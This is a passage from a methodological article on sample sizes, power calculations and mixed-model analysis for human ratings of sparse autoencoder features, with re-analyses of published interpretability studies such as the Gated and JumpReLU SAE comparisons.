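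which is 0.94 for 10 neurons, 0.79 for 30 and 0.50 for 60. The reported values shrink almost exactly as this factor predicts if neurons' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.098. In a study that draws 60 neurons from a population of thousands, the factor is practically 1, and the standard error is $0.098/\sqrt{60}$, or about 0.013 instead of 0.006. Even the reference score from all 80 neurons has a standard error of 0.011.

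The depth designs leave out the same error, because they keep the same 80 neurons every time. Including it raises the 0.0083 for ten images to between 0.011 and 0.014, about the same as for 60 neurons. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that breadth is better. Colin and colleagues also give a stronger reason: only adding features brings the estimate closer to the score of the whole population, as the term $\sigma^2_F/q$ also implies.

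In the pilot, tripling the trials on one image reduced the standard deviation from 0.0376 to 0.0278, less than the reduction to 0.0217 expected if the responses were independent. This is because responses to the same image are all affected by that image's difficulty. When a feature gets several responses, each rater should therefore see it with different test examples.

### The rule of 1,600 observations

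A planner who would rather not estimate variances may look for a rule of thumb. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for experiments on response times, for instance 40 people who each respond to 40 words per condition. Applied to two SAEs, this would mean 1,600 responses for each. The power then depends almost entirely on how many features share those responses:

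| Features per SAE | Raters | Power to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 24% |
| 40 | 40 | 37% |
| 80 | 20 | 52% |
| 1,600 | 54 | 91% |

The rule comes from priming experiments, mainly the data set with 1,020 participants and an effect of 16 milliseconds. Simulated experiments drawn from this data set needed about 3,200 observations (1,600 per condition) when the response times were transformed to reduce noise, and about 6,000 when they were not. The rule is meant for differences of around 15 milliseconds, about a tenth of the standard deviation of single responses. The imagined study's 5-point difference is an eighth of the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong answer, so the two problems are similarly hard in that respect.

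In a priming experiment, the same words appear in both conditions, so differences between words in average response time cancel out. In the main data set, these differences had a standard deviation of 44 milliseconds. The priming effect also varied from word to word, and this variation remained, but its standard deviation was only 4.5 milliseconds. With so little variation between items, the number of observations matters much more than how they are divided. Two SAEs, however, have different features, so all the variation between features stays in the comparison.

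The tutorial states that the rule applies only if the items appear in all conditions. It cites a study that compared common and rare words, where the conditions necessarily used different words. With 40 people, the researchers needed 160 words per condition (6,400 observations) to detect a difference of 20 milliseconds. With 40 words per condition (exactly 1,600 observations), they could reliably detect only a difference of 40 milliseconds.

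### Simulating the study

The formulas assume equal numbers of responses, normally distributed variation and a comparison of two methods. Real studies can lose raters, have most scores near 100%, or compare several methods at several layers. A simulation can include all of this. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) describes three steps: simulate many data sets, analyse each one, and count how many give a significant result. The procedure for the imagined study is as follows.

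1. Choose the number of features and raters, and write down which rater judges which feature.
2. Draw an accuracy for each feature, around 82.5% for A and 77.5% for B. Draw a general skill and a half-gap for each rater.
3. For each planned trial, combine these into a probability of answering correctly, and draw a right or wrong answer with that probability.
4. Remove as many raters and responses as the quality checks are likely to reject.
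5. Analyse the simulated answers with exactly the test planned for the real ones, and record whether the difference is significant and which SAE is ahead.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times. The power is the share of runs with a significant result in the right direction.

Card and colleagues used 200 runs for each setting. If the true power is 80%, the estimated power has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points with 200 runs and 0.9 with 2,000.

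In step 2, if A's features followed a bell curve around 82.5% with a standard deviation of 12 points, about 7% of them would have an accuracy above 100%. Capping these at 100% would lower A's average more than B's, so the true difference in the simulation would be 4.8 points instead of 5. Researchers can avoid this by drawing the accuracies from a distribution that stays between 0 and 1, such as the beta distribution, or by adding up all the effects on a log-odds scale and converting the total into a probability. If they use the log-odds scale, they have to adjust the spreads until the simulated features and raters vary by the intended number of points.

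Researchers who have data from a similar study can use software for most of this calculation. The R packages simr and mixedpower take a mixed model fitted to the existing data, generate new responses from it for different numbers of raters or features, and refit the model each time. Both can handle right-or-wrong answers, and Kumle and colleagues explain both with worked examples. By default, mixedpower assumes that the true difference is as large as the one in the existing data, which is risky because published differences tend to be too large. Researchers can instead enter the smallest difference they care about. The existing data must not come from the study whose power is in question, as Kumle and colleagues also insist, because power calculated from a study's own result adds no information beyond its p-value.

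The researchers can also run the same program with the true difference set to zero. About 5% of the results should then be significant, and a much higher share means that the planned analysis leaves out a source of variation. They can also try between-feature standard deviations of, say, 10, 12 and 18 points to see whether the design would still have reasonable power if features vary more than the pilot suggested.

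## Analysing the ratings

A sample-size calculation holds only if the analysis of the real ratings includes the same sources of variation as the calculation. A mixed model has a random term for each source, and the study design determines which terms it needs.

### One model for each layout

In the imagined study, SAEs A and B have their own features and every rater judges both SAEs. The response of rater $r$ to feature $f$ is

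$$y_{rf} = \beta_0 + R_r + F_f + (\beta_1 + G_r)\,x_f + e_{rf}$$

Here $x_f$ is +0.5 for A's features and −0.5 for B's, so $\beta_1$ is the difference between the two SAEs' accuracies and $\beta_0$ is their average. $R_r$ is the rater's general skill, $F_f$ is the feature's clarity and $e_{rf}$ is chance variation. $G_r$ is how much the rater's gap between A and B differs from the average gap. With this coding, $G_r$ has a standard deviation of 4 points in the imagined study.

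In lme4 the same model is `y ~ x + (x | rater) + (1 | feature)`. The term `(x | rater)` covers $R_r$, called a random intercept, and $G_r$, called a random slope. The term `(1 | feature)` covers $F_f$.

Barr and colleagues' rule is to include a random intercept for raters if each rater gives more than one response, and a random slope if each gives more than one response under each method. The same rule applies to features. A feature that exists only in A gets no slope, because it can't be rated under B.

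```
# Fully crossed: every rater judges every feature under both methods
y ~ x + (x | rater) + (x | feature) + (1 | rater:feature)

# Counterbalanced: shared features, but a rater sees each one only once
y ~ x + (x | rater) + (x | feature)

# Own features, shared raters (with or without blocks)
y ~ x + (x | rater) + (1 | feature)

# Shared features, separate raters
y ~ x + (1 | rater) + (x | feature)

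# Own features, separate raters
y ~ x + (1 | rater) + (1 | feature)

# Own features, shared raters, one response per feature
y ~ x + (x | rater)
```

The term `(1 | rater:feature)` accounts for raters who do unusually well on particular features, such as an angler on a fishing feature. The last model has no feature term because, with one response per feature, differences between features become part of the chance variation. A study with several dictionaries per method also needs `(1 | dictionary)`. Each feature needs a unique label, because lme4 treats feature 17 of A and feature 17 of B as one feature if the data file lists both as "17".

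Recent studies of explanations often fit such models but leave out a term. *SketchXplain* (2026), which tested sketches as explanations of an image classifier, had the participant as its only random effect, so its p-values don't account for the choice of images. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, included random effects for both participants and items. Their participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with one of four levels of help from a model that bases its prediction on named concepts. All four groups saw emails from the same set of 30, and about 30 people in each group judged each email. Under the rule, the statistical models therefore needed a slope for emails, but they had only intercepts. The effect of the help did vary between emails. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw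 its concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only its prediction. A second analysis let the effect of the help depend on whether the model was right and whether the email was fraudulent, but not on anything else about the email.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used only intercepts, for participants and for the 678 texts that all conditions shared. The missing slope matters less with so many texts, because few people judge the same text under the same condition.

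Studies that test a whole dictionary can treat features as fixed, which simplifies the analysis. Sun and colleagues gave raters every concept that each method extracted. Comparing the raters' averages is enough for a claim about those concepts.

### How many random terms

Barr and colleagues argue that a study designed to test a hypothesis should use the maximal model, which has every random term the design allows. They simulated experiments in which 24 people responded to 12 or 24 items, with no true difference between the conditions. When the same items appeared in both conditions, models with only random intercepts gave false positives 44% of the time with 12 items and 50% with 24. The maximal model gave 6% in both cases. When each condition had its own items, as when comparing two SAEs, the false positive rates with 12 and 24 items were 10% and 11% for the intercept-only model, and 7%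 and 6% for the maximal model.

Leaving out the participants' slopes makes the test less conservative if participants differ in how they respond to the conditions. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) still makes this mistake, and calls the omission "a deliberate, more conservative specification".

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, reply that the maximal model can reduce power. They simulated 50 people who each responded to 20 items under two conditions, with a true effect of 25 milliseconds that was the same for every person and item. The maximal model detected the effect 36% of the time, and the intercept-only model detected it 46% of the time. The maximal model's false positive rate was 3%, below the intended 5%.

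One proposed procedure starts from the maximal model and removes terms one at a time until the fit gets significantly worse. The test uses a threshold of 20% instead of 5%, so that it doesn't remove terms too readily. When the effect varied across people and items with a standard deviation of up to about 40 milliseconds, this procedure had more power than the maximal model and not many more false positives. The advantage was larger with 30 people and 10 items.

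Both groups agree that ignoring large slopes is wrong, and they reached different conclusions partly because they simulated slopes of different sizes. In Barr and colleagues' simulations, the effect varied across people about as much as single responses varied. In Matuschek and colleagues' simulations, the standard deviation was 300 milliseconds for single responses and at most 120 for the effect. The imagined study's standard deviations are 38 points for single responses and 4 for the effect. On Matuschek and colleagues' scale, those 4 points correspond to about 32 milliseconds, where the simpler model had the advantage.

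But neither group simulated fewer than 24 people. Barr and colleagues warn that a real slope often can't be detected in a small data set, so a procedure that depends on the data will remove it. Suppose five raters each judge 100 features from each SAE. By a rough calculation, the 20% test would remove the raters' slopes in at least seven studies out of ten, even though they are real. The analysis would then assume that everyone has the same gap between A and B. Researchers who have only a few raters but want to generalise to other people should therefore decide in advance to keep this term and accept the loss of power. Removing a slope for features is safer, because a study usually has enough features to show whether the slope matters.

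Sometimes the software can't find a stable solution for the maximal model. Barr and colleagues recommend first removing the correlation between intercepts and slopes, which made almost no difference to false positives in their simulations. In lme4 this means writing `(x || rater)`, where `x` has to be a number such as ±0.5, not a text label.

### Right-or-wrong answers

A linear model can predict accuracies above 100%. A logistic model avoids this by working with the log-odds of a correct answer, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which have no upper or lower limit:

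`glmer(correct ~ x + (x | rater) + (1 | feature), family = binomial)`

The random terms are the same, but there is no separate term for chance variation, because the probability of a correct answer already determines it. The model expresses the difference between methods as an odds ratio, which readers easily misunderstand. In the imagined study, accuracies of 82.5% and 77.5% correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.4, but A's raters don't give 40% more correct answers. Researchers should use the model to predict each method's accuracy and report the difference in percentage points.

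The difference in percentage points and its interval should come from the same model as the odds ratio, because separate analyses can disagree. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared one kind of explanation with showing only the AI's solution. The odds ratio for accuracy was significant in its mixed model, but a separate comparison of proportions gave a difference of 7.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero.

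The ordinary logistic curve falls to 0%, but a rater who guesses in a two-way forced choice scores 50%. A model with a chance level $c$ corrects this:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

where $\eta$ is the sum of the fixed and random effects. Suppose one change raises accuracy from 55% to 60% and another from 90% to 95%. The ordinary logistic model treats the second improvement as nearly four times as large as the first. With $c = 0.5$, the two are equal. The R package brms can fit this version. The correction matters most when many features are close to chance, and it assumes that the chance level is known. Colin and colleagues found baselines above 50% that differed between models.

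If raters get almost everything right with both methods, the test can't show which one is clearer, and no statistical model can recover the difference. Barr and colleagues also warn that logistic mixed models often fail to converge when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Slightly harder trials help with both problems, so a pilot should check whether scores are near 100%.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, provide an example of a logistic analysis. They showed 796 crowdworkers explanations of two models that predict rental prices, and asked which model would be more accurate on new listings. Each person did ten trials with one of four kinds of explanation, including a placebo with random content. The researchers fitted a Bayesian model in brms:

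$$P(\text{correct}) = \text{logit}^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{person}} + \beta_{\text{item}} + X\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the person's ability, $\beta$ is how easy the item is, and $X\theta$ contains the kind of explanation, the type of data and other fixed effects.

The raw percentages would have been misleading. On one of the two types of data, people with the placebo were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, which was the right answer for six of the ten items. The items varied more than the people did, with a standard deviation of at least 0.59 in log-odds, or about 15 points near 50% accuracy. The study therefore had 796 people but only ten examples of its largest source of variation. All explanation types also shared the same items, so by Barr and colleagues' rule the model needs a term for how much an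 explanation's effect varies from item to item, which the published formula doesn't include.

### Ordered ratings

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students judged whether features were interpretable by answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Scoring these answers as 2, 1 and 0 assumes that the step from "No" to "Maybe" is as large as the step from "Maybe" to "Yes". An ordinal model estimates the size of each step instead. It assumes that the rater has a continuous impression of the feature and that thresholds $\tau_k$ divide this impression into the available answers:

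$$P(\text{rating} = k) = \Phi(\tau_k - \eta) - \Phi(\tau_{k-1} - \eta)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The R package ordinal fits it with

`clmm(rating ~ x + (x | rater) + (1 | feature), link = "probit")`

where `rating` is an ordered category.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, measured how much power is lost by analysing ordinal ratings with a linear model. They fitted ordinal models to existing ratings of machine-written text and used them to simulate comparisons of two systems, with 3 or 10 ratings per text and 50, 100 or 500 texts. They then analysed each simulated data set with both an ordinal and a linear model. The ordinal model had more power throughout, especially for small differences and noisy ratings. With 50 texts, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100.

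This probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the simulated ratings came from an ordinal model and so met its assumptions exactly. Howcroft and Rieser also corrected the linear model's p-values for small samples, but the ordinal package makes no such correction. Still, the ordinal model's only drawback is that its result takes some effort to explain. Its estimate is in units of the hidden impression, so researchers should also report how often raters gave each answer for each method, as a percentage. The standard version assumes that impressions are equally spread out for both methods. If they aren't, and many ratings are at one end of the scale, average scores can even rank the methods in the wrong order.

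### Three to seven raters

With so few raters, researchers can't estimate precisely how much the gap between methods varies from rater to rater. They can handle this in several ways, all imperfect.

One is to raise the threshold for significance. If differences between raters are the main source of error, the threshold depends on the number of raters minus one:

| Raters | Threshold in standard errors | Smallest p-value if every rater favours A |
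|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 25% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 2.57 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 2.45 | 1.6% |

The R package lmerTest estimates suitable degrees of freedom for linear models, but not for logistic ones. Howcroft and Rieser used it because Card and colleagues had judged significance directly from lme4's output, which has no such correction. With few raters, the model often estimates their slopes as zero. The correction then fails, and the software sets the significance threshold almost as if raters didn't matter.

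Another option is to average each feature's score over the raters, compare A's features with B's, and limit the claim to those raters. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated 100 SAE features under each of several ways of visualising them. A test on features could show that those four people found one visualisation clearer, but it would be misleading as a claim about people in general. For example, suppose five raters score 100 features from each of two equally good methods, and the gap between the methods varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 11 points, as in Card and colleagues' high-variance setting. If the standard deviation is 26 points for single ratings and 12 for features, the test on features gives a false positive about 40% of the time.

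Researchers can also show the gap for each rater separately. If all of them favour A, the last column of the table gives the p-value of a sign test, which can't reach 5% with fewer than six raters. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) found that written explanations improved people's sense of understanding in all seven of its scenarios, and the same test gives a p-value of 1.6% for that result. But raters who judge the same features may agree only because A happened to get the clearer ones. Raters may also disagree by chance, since in the imagined study a rater whose true gap is 5 points in favour of A has about a 30% chance of scoring higher on B after 60 trials.

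A bootstrap estimates the error by resampling the data. The computer draws raters at random with replacement, does the same for each SAE's features, and recalculates the difference from the chosen raters' responses to the chosen features. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. Resampling only the raters or only the features would leave out the other source of error. Even when both are resampled, the interval is too narrow if raters' gaps are the main source of error, because it doesn't use the higher thresholds in the table. The interval is too wide if single responses are the main source, because both rounds of resampling add chance variation. With five raters and 100 features per SAE, the imagined study's interval would be about 30% too wide.

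A Bayesian model adds an assumption about how much raters are likely to differ, which prevents the estimated variation between raters from being zero. With five raters, this assumption strongly affects the result, so researchers should report the result under at least two plausible assumptions.

If a study can recruit only a handful of experts, the most defensible choice is usually to run the test on features, limit the claim to those experts, and report each expert's difference between the methods.

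### Several methods, and claims of no difference

A study of five SAEs has ten possible pairs. Testing each pair at the 5% level would make at least one false positive too likely, so the threshold has to be stricter. With a Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests, comparing all ten pairs requires about 70% more data for the same power. Comparing only one new SAE with the four others requires about 40% more, so researchers should decide which comparisons matter before they collect data.

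All five SAEs can go into one mixed model, but `(method | rater)` then has 15 variances and correlations to estimate, which is too many for most studies. The terms `(1 | rater) + (1 | rater:method)` need only two variances. They still let each rater favour some methods over others, but assume that this variation is equally large for all methods.

A comparison that isn't significant doesn't show that two methods are equal. Bogani and colleagues report corrected p-values of 1 for the differences between their three groups with AI support, who were right 81%, 83% and 83% of the time. The correction multiplied each p-value by six and capped it at 1, so any original value above 0.17 would have become 1. With nearly 900 responses per group, chance variation alone gives the difference between two groups a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The data therefore can't rule out a true difference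 of 4 or 5 points between the group at 81% and either group at 83%.

An equivalence test can support a claim of no important difference. The researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, say 5 points, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the methods. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5, they can conclude at the 5% level that any difference is smaller than 5 points. A study with 80% power to detect a 5-point difference has a 75% chance of passing this test if the methods are equal, but only a 50% chance if they differ by 2 points. Leaving out a random term is as harmful here as in an ordinary test, because the interval becomes too narrow and different methods can look equivalent.

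### Excluding raters and reporting results

Inattentive raters make both methods look worse and make the difference between them harder to detect. Researchers should write down the rule for excluding these raters before seeing the results, and base it on checks separate from the main task. Excluding people for low accuracy on the main task would raise the scores and could remove more raters from the harder method.

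The share of raters lost is difficult to predict. Bogani and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or left the browser tab more than three times. This removed 9% of participants from the study with emails but 38% from a similar study with pictures of birds. If each rater judges only one method, researchers should report losses separately for each method.

Excluding people based on what they do after being assigned to a method is riskier. Bogani and colleagues let one group edit the concepts that the model had detected, and they report that group's accuracy both with and without the people who never made an edit. Those who made edits may have been more careful to begin with, and the other groups still include their less careful members, so only the comparison that keeps everyone is a fair test of the method.

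Many papers don't report enough for others to check the analysis or use it to plan a study. Of the 20 articles with mixed models that Barr and colleagues surveyed, six gave no information about the random terms. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) concludes that human evaluations of generated text rarely produce replicable results, partly because of poor documentation.

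The most useful thing to publish is the data file, with one row per response. Each row should identify the rater, the feature, the method, the test example and the position in the session. Excluded responses should stay in the file, with the reason each was excluded. The paper should give the line of model code, how the method was coded, the difference in points with its interval, and the standard deviation of every random term.

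The standard deviation of raters' average scores includes chance variation as well as true differences between raters, so it is not a substitute for the standard deviation of those differences. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice about vehicle listings, reports a standard deviation of 0.115 in participants' accuracy. Each participant did 16 trials, and at accuracies between 50% and 80%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.125. The participants may have hardly differed in skill, and a planner who took 0.115 as the true variation between raters would recruit far too many of them.

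## What published studies could have detected

Readers can estimate the smallest difference a study could have detected from its confidence interval, even if the study published no power analysis. In comparisons between SAE designs, that difference is often larger than the one the study observed.

### Gated SAEs and 171 pairs of features

One of the best-documented comparisons comes from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who introduced the Gated SAE in April 2024. In the basic design, the penalty that keeps most features inactive also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly the others are active. A Gated SAE computes separately which features are active and how strongly, and the penalty applies only to the first computation. It needs about half as many active features as the basic design for similar reconstruction quality. The researchers wanted to know whether its features were also at least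 as easy to interpret.

The study compared two SAE designs, with SAEs of each trained at 15 places in the language model Pythia-2.8B and 12 in Gemma-7B. Five raters each judged one feature of each design at every place in Pythia, for a total of 150 features. Seven raters did the same for Gemma, but one of them judged twice as many features, bringing the total to 192. The raters saw the features in random order without knowing which design they came from. For each feature, they wrote an explanation if they could find one and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was interpretable.

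The researchers then paired each Gated feature with a baseline feature that the same rater had judged at the same place, which gave 171 pairs. Taking the difference between the two ratings in each pair cancels out the rater's general leniency and the overall clarity of the place. Each feature had only one rating, so the spread of the 171 differences already includes the variation between features.

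With the answers scored as 0, 1 and 2, Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, equivalent to 13 in every 100 features moving up one answer, for example from "No" to "Maybe". A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.060, and the 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26.

A 90% interval extends about 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the standard error is 0.26/(2 × 1.645), or 0.079. A one-sided test at the 5% level has a threshold of 1.645 standard errors, and 80% power requires another 0.84. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 2.49 × 0.079, or about 0.20 points. The standard deviation of the differences within pairs is $0.079 \times \sqrt{171}$, or 1.03 points, which gives the number of pairs needed to detect a true difference of 0.13:

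$$\left(\frac{2.49 \times 1.03}{0.13}\right)^2 \approx 390$$

The same calculation works for other differences.

| True difference (0–2 scale) | Power with 171 pairs | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16% | 2,640 |
| 0.10 | 35% | 660 |
| 0.13 | 50% | 390 |
| 0.20 | 81% | 165 |
| 0.30 | 98% | 73 |

A two-sided test would need about 500 pairs, compared with 390 for a one-sided test. The larger study would still have been feasible. If the two groups of raters did not overlap, 390 pairs would have required 65 ratings per person instead of about 28.

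These figures are somewhat optimistic because the test treats the 171 pairs as independent, although at most 12 people rated them. Suppose the advantage of Gated SAEs varied between raters as much as in Card and colleagues' high-variance setting, a standard deviation of 0.22 points on this scale. The standard error for a claim about raters in general would then be about 0.10, and the minimum detectable difference would be 0.25.

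The study had even less power for each language model separately. The intervals were −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma, so the minimum detectable differences were about 0.30 and 0.25. The researchers also tested whether the advantage of Gated SAEs differed between the two models, and got a p-value of 0.95. By the same calculation, that test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 points or more between the two advantages, which is more than three times the overall advantage. The result is therefore weak evidence that the advantage was the same in both models.

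Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated features are "at least comparable" to baseline features. The interval supports this for the raters in the study, because its lower end is zero, which makes a noticeable disadvantage unlikely. In the abstract they make the stronger claim that the two designs are "similarly interpretable", but the data are also compatible with an advantage of 0.26 points for Gated SAEs, equivalent to about a quarter of all features moving up by one answer.

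### Why a result can't measure its own power

The 50% in the table is the study's power if the true difference equals the observed one. The study was meant to estimate the true difference, so the 50% can't show that it missed a real difference through bad luck.

The 50% follows directly from the interval. Because the interval ends at zero, the estimate lies exactly on the threshold for significance. If the true difference were equal to this estimate, half of all repeats would land above the threshold and half below. In general, the "observed power" of a one-sided test is

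$$\Phi(z - 1.645)$$

where $z$ is the observed difference divided by its standard error and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The p-value also depends only on $z$, so observed power is just the p-value on another scale. A study with 12 raters and a study with 1,200 raters have the same observed power if they have the same p-value. Results that aren't significant always have an observed power below 50%, so low observed power can't explain why a result wasn't significant. Card and colleagues advise against the calculation for this reason, and add that a significant result doesn't imply high power either.

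The minimum detectable difference avoids this problem because it uses only the standard error. It would still be 0.20 if the raters had preferred the baseline features. The figure of 390 pairs is also legitimate if somebody chose 0.13 as a target. It is risky as a forecast, because a study would need about 1,560 pairs if the true difference were half as large.

### Similar, or not shown to differ?

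Three months later, several of the same researchers published *Jumping Ahead*, which introduced the JumpReLU SAE. It sets a feature's activation to zero unless the activation exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for that feature. The researchers compared it with Gated SAEs and with TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest activations.

The study used 81 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, covering three designs at three layers, three sites and three levels of sparsity (about 20, 75 and 150 active features). Five raters, again without knowing the design, each judged one feature from every SAE and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it responded mostly to one thing. This gave 405 ratings, or 135 per design.

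The paper gives the share of each answer for each design, with confidence intervals. It concludes that the designs are similarly interpretable because the distributions look alike. If half of a design's answers were "Yes", the interval for that share would extend about 8 percentage points in each direction, and the interval for the difference between two such shares would extend about 12 points. One design could therefore have had 10 more interpretable features per hundred than another without the study detecting the difference.

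Pairing the ratings by rater, layer, site and sparsity would have made the comparison more precise. If the differences within pairs varied as much as in the Gated study, 135 pairs would give a standard error of 0.089 points and a minimum detectable difference of 0.25 points in a two-sided test. Gated SAEs had shown an advantage of 0.13 points over the baseline, and the test would have only 31% power to detect a difference of that size. Correcting for the comparison of three designs would reduce the power further.

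So the study neither refuted nor established the claim that the designs are similar. Suppose it had used an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 points, meaning that differences up to that size count as unimportant. With 135 pairs, two equally good designs would have passed only 45% of the time. Raising that to 80% would have required about 230 pairs, which would have taken nine raters instead of five. With a margin of 0.1 points, the same 80% chance would have required about 915 pairs.

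The automated scores in *Jumping Ahead* are a reason not to assume that the designs are identical. A language model scored 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs, and in this larger sample the average score was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs. However, an automated score measures something different from a person's rating.

### Large gaps need few features

Comparisons between SAE features and neurons need much smaller samples. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, random SAE features scored 52.8 out of 100, 20.2 points more than random neurons. The Gated study's difference of 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 2 is equivalent to 6.5 points out of 100. The difference between SAE features and neurons is about three times as large, so detecting it would take about a tenth of the sample if the ratings were equally variable.

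The appendix on these ratings gives neither the number of raters nor the spread of the scores, but the averages limit how large the spread can be. It would be largest if every score were 0 or 100. Even then, 90 SAE features and 90 neurons with one independent rating each would be enough for 80% power. With a more plausible standard deviation of 30 points, 35 of each would be enough.

The study also rated the 30 SAE features that contributed most to each of two tasks. These scored 81.5 for a task about people's professions and 62.3 for a task about matching verbs to their subjects. The researchers conclude that features involved in such tasks are more interpretable than random ones. The professions features scored almost 29 points higher than random features, a gap large enough to detect with 30 features. The verb features scored only 9.5 points higher. With a standard deviation of 30 points,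 a comparison using 30 task features can't reliably detect a gap of less than 15 points, however many random features it includes.

The raters came from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. The researchers expect that a random sample of people would have disagreed more. A study with raters who disagreed more would need more of them to detect the same gap.

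Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used a similar number of features in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They inspected 30 random live features from each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small and reported what percentage were interpretable. The percentage ranged from 60% in one layer to 97% in three others and averaged 80%.

With 30 features and a true share of 80%, a layer's percentage has a standard error of 7.3 points, and the minimum detectable difference between two layers is 29 points. If all 12 layers had a true share of 80%, the highest and lowest observed percentages would still differ by about 24 points on average. The observed range was 37 points, and a chi-squared test on the 12 percentages gives a p-value of about 0.001. So the layers probably differ, but the samples are too small to rank most of them. To detect a difference of 5 points between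 two layers, the researchers would have needed to inspect about 1,000 features from each. Kissane and colleagues point out that the sample is small and that human judgement may be flawed.

### Sample sizes in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies vary widely in size. The first table lists four that compare methods based on people's answers. These are examples, not a systematic survey. A dash means the paper's main text doesn't give the number.

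| Study | What it compares | Features | Raters | Responses per feature | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (2025) | Four ways of finding concepts | 20 per method on each of 7 data sets | 42 | 3 | Intruder test |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) | SAE features and neurons | 640 per layer, both kinds together | The authors, plus 16 non-experts | — | "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" |
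| *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) | Ways of visualising features | 100 | 4 people and 2 AI models | Up to 4 from people for each visualisation | Rating |
| Colin and colleagues (2026) | Six image models | 545 to 1,305 per model | 377 | 1.3 to 3.1 on average | Finding the feature in a new image |

A study can gain a lot from repeating a comparison, as Sun and colleagues did with their intruder test. Their own method, ECO-Concept, had the highest accuracy on all seven data sets. But each accuracy comes from only 60 responses, three for each of 20 concepts. On restaurant reviews, raters found the intruder 76.7% of the time with ECO-Concept and 66.7% with Cockatiel, the closest competitor overall. The standard error of this difference is about 8 points, so the minimum detectable difference is about 23 points. The largest lead over Cockatiel, 13 points on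 news articles, is only just at the threshold for significance, even without a correction for testing seven data sets. On two other data sets, ECO-Concept led by one answer out of 60.

ECO-Concept leads Cockatiel by an average of 7.9 points across the seven data sets, and a t-test on the seven leads gives a p-value of 0.004. This test also accounts for chance differences between training runs, because the researchers trained each method separately on each data set. Together, the data sets therefore provide fairly strong evidence that ECO-Concept's concepts are clearer than Cockatiel's, although no single data set does.

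In another of their tasks, which had no such repetition, raters saw an explanation of a classifier's decision and had to work out what the classifier had predicted. The researchers used 20 texts from each of two data sets, with three raters per text. On beer reviews, raters were right 98.3% of the time with ECO-Concept's explanations and 96.7% with Cockatiel's, or 59 and 58 times out of 60. A difference of one answer is almost no evidence about which explanations are better.

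*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compared SAE features with neurons, a difference that is easier to detect. If half of the 640 examples per layer were neurons and each example had one rating, the minimum detectable difference would be at most 11 points out of 100, even with the largest possible spread of ratings. That is about half the gap in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Both the authors and the non-experts rated SAE features higher in every layer. The same sample would be too small to reliably detect a 5-point difference between two SAE designs, unless the ratings varied much less than the maximum assumed here.

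In other studies, people only check whether an automated score is trustworthy.

| Study | Features | Raters | Responses per feature | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose (2025) | 56 | The two authors | 10 to 20 | Intruder test |
| *From Input to Output* (2026) | 40 | Two researchers | 2 | Rating the quality of an explanation |

These samples are meant to test whether people and the automated score agree about individual features, and a few dozen features can show whether they roughly do. They are too small for comparing methods. If two raters did one intruder trial on each of 40 features, 20 from each SAE, the minimum detectable difference would be 27 points, given the imagined study's variances.

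In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose an extra training penalty that discourages an SAE from splitting one concept between several features. They compared five kinds of SAE using an automated score on 128 features from each, and report that the penalty didn't significantly affect interpretability. Participants in their user study only checked the language model that produced the score. If features' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, 128 features per SAE can reliably detect a difference of about 5 points. A smaller loss of interpretability could easily have gone unnoticed, and the user study couldn't have revealed it because participants didn't compare the SAEs.

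### The same problem in text generation

Researchers who evaluate machine-written text have examined their sample sizes more systematically. Card and colleagues collected papers from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing, and extracted every comparison in which people had rated a new system and the best existing one on a scale. They found 117 such comparisons in 41 papers.

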